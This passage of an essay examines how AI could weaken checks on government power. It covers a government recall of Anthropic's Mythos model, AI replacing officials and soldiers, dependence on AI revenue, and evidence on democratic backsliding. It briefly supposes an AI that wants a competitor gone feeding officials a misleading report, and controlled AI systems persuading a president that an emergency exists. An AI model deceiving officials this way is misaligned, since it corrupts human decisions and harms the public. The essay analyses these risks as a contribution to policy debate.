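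A court might have agreed with Anthropic, but probably not quickly. After two weeks the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and less than three weeks after imposing the restrictions it lifted the rest, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the episode still turned the government's voluntary scheme for testing new models into licensing in practice, since every developer now knows what may follow a refusal.

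In this case the government needed one evening, which seems to weaken Cotra's worry that a government might act too slowly against an AI company, at least while the company is willing to obey. The government could not have done the same to a model that anyone can download, because no company could have recalled the copies.

The speed would also help a persuader who wants to block something. If Sacks is right about how it began, one credible report to a few officials got two leading models withdrawn worldwide before any outsider could check the claim. A rival company, or an AI that wanted a competitor gone, could try to supply a misleading report. Officials could reduce that risk by having a second team reproduce the problem before acting, though the delay might be harmful if the danger were real.

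### Three million people who can drag their feet

Most orders take many more people to carry out than the June letter did. In his 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein argues that this dependence on other people has limited presidents more than the Constitution has. The US executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, who may delay, misread or quietly resist an order, or never hear of it. Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened.

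Presidents have time to think about perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have agencies use it to check every memo. The president would in effect have an opinion on everything, down to the labelling of organic food. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Meta could not have stopped this use because it had released the model openly.

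Rozenshtein expects AI to expand presidential power in other ways too. Presidents could enforce laws that officials now enforce selectively for lack of staff, flood public debate with government messages, and finish a cyber operation before Congress knew it had begun. He argues that most of this would fit within current constitutional law, so he doubts that courts would stop it.

An illegal order is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 200 officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order succeeds only about 2 percent of the time. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time, even though the remaining officials are as likely to refuse as before. This rough calculation assumes that officials decide independently. In practice, one refusal may prompt others, or a few dismissals may frighten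 everyone into silence.

The model might control less than Rozenshtein fears. Officials who know that an AI checks their memos could learn to write what it approves of and carry on as before. Friction also stops lawful orders from elected presidents, and Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster and fairer. The government listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That shows rapid adoption, but not how many of the systems affect officials' decisions.

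*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), a reply to Rozenshtein, argues that the bigger change will be an AI that advises the president directly. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. Some limits would remain, including the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, the law on keeping presidential records, and Congress's power to attach conditions to funding. None would stop a president from believing the model. DiNapoli treats as an open question whether a president may legally defer to an AI model.

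### When the state no longer needs its people

Officials are only one of the groups a state depends on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because institutions need them, and think this dependence may matter more than elections. A state needs its citizens' taxes, so it has reason to educate them and let them prosper. It needs them as soldiers and police, whose families live among the people they would have to suppress. It also needs officials, who can use judgment in applying the law.

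If most tax revenue came from AI and AI did most of the government's work, citizens could still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Researchers dispute how much oil harms democracy, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. That gives some hope for countries whose institutions are strong before AI revenue arrives, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government, and AI might remove that need.

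The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organised resistance. It describes pressures that reinforce one another but few that counter them, as if people would do nothing as they lost influence. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Workers displaced by AI are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently.

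He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, and the votes against data centres are early evidence for his view. But resistance can fail, as it did for the textile workers, partly because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about soldiers sympathising with the resisters, so resistance probably has its best chance while the state still needs people.

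Rival AI companies are a less dependable check than rival institutions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A company can veto the use of its own model, but the government can still use a competitor's if the competitor is willing to supply it.

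### How often elected leaders succeed

Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when elected leaders weaken the courts, legislatures and elections that limit them. Kurt Weyland studied 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 and found that seven destroyed democracy. But Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found that once a democracy had begun a substantial decline, only about one in five avoided breaking down.

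The results differ mostly because Weyland included leaders who never got far, while Boese and colleagues looked only at countries where the damage was already serious. Together the findings suggest that checks usually hold against a leader's first attempts to remove them but often fail once the leader has broken some of them. Boese and colleagues also found that democracies with strong courts were more likely to survive, though strong courts may partly be a sign of other strengths.

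Breakdown need not be permanent. Marina Nord and colleagues (2025) found that about half of all periods of democratic decline since 1900 later turned into recoveries, and 73 percent of those in the last 30 years did. But veto points can slow a recovery. In Poland, the party that had filled the courts with its allies lost its parliamentary majority in 2023, but a president allied with it could still veto attempts to undo the changes.

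An open attempt to remove a check can fail within hours. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in and voted 190–0 to end it. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. Yoon lifted martial law the same night and lost his office the following April. If the soldiers had obeyed, the vote might not have taken place.

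All these figures come from a time when leaders needed such soldiers. If AI could replace those soldiers, the figures would overstate how secure checks are.

### Persuasion, crisis, law and force

In these cases, better arguments alone seldom removed a veto. Weyland found that populists destroyed democracy only where weak institutions coincided with an unusual opportunity, such as a severe crisis they could solve or a huge windfall from oil and gas. Hungary's governing party could replace judges because it had won two-thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the vote in 2010. The Commerce Department turned to a legal order after a request had, by Sacks's account, failed.

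A leader may not need to convince supporters that the checks should be removed. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates and estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for acting undemocratically. The rest cared more about their party and its policies. A leader who persuades people on taxes or immigration could therefore gain the power to remove veto points that voters never thought about.

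Persuasion matters most when a few people have to decide whether a crisis justifies an exception. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs was persuasive, but at first it led only to a committee and $6,000 for research. The large programme came later, and it also depended on British scientists showing that a bomb was practical and on the United States entering the war.

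An AI could not easily start a war by arguing for one in public, but it might write a president an assessment saying that an attack is coming. Rozenshtein warns that a president's own AI systems may soon judge what counts as an emergency. Someone who controlled those systems would have to convince only the president, who would already expect the systems to be right. Rozenshtein suggests making emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. If renewal required a vote in Congress, that person would have to convince Congress too. But Congress would have to pass that rule first, and the president could veto it.
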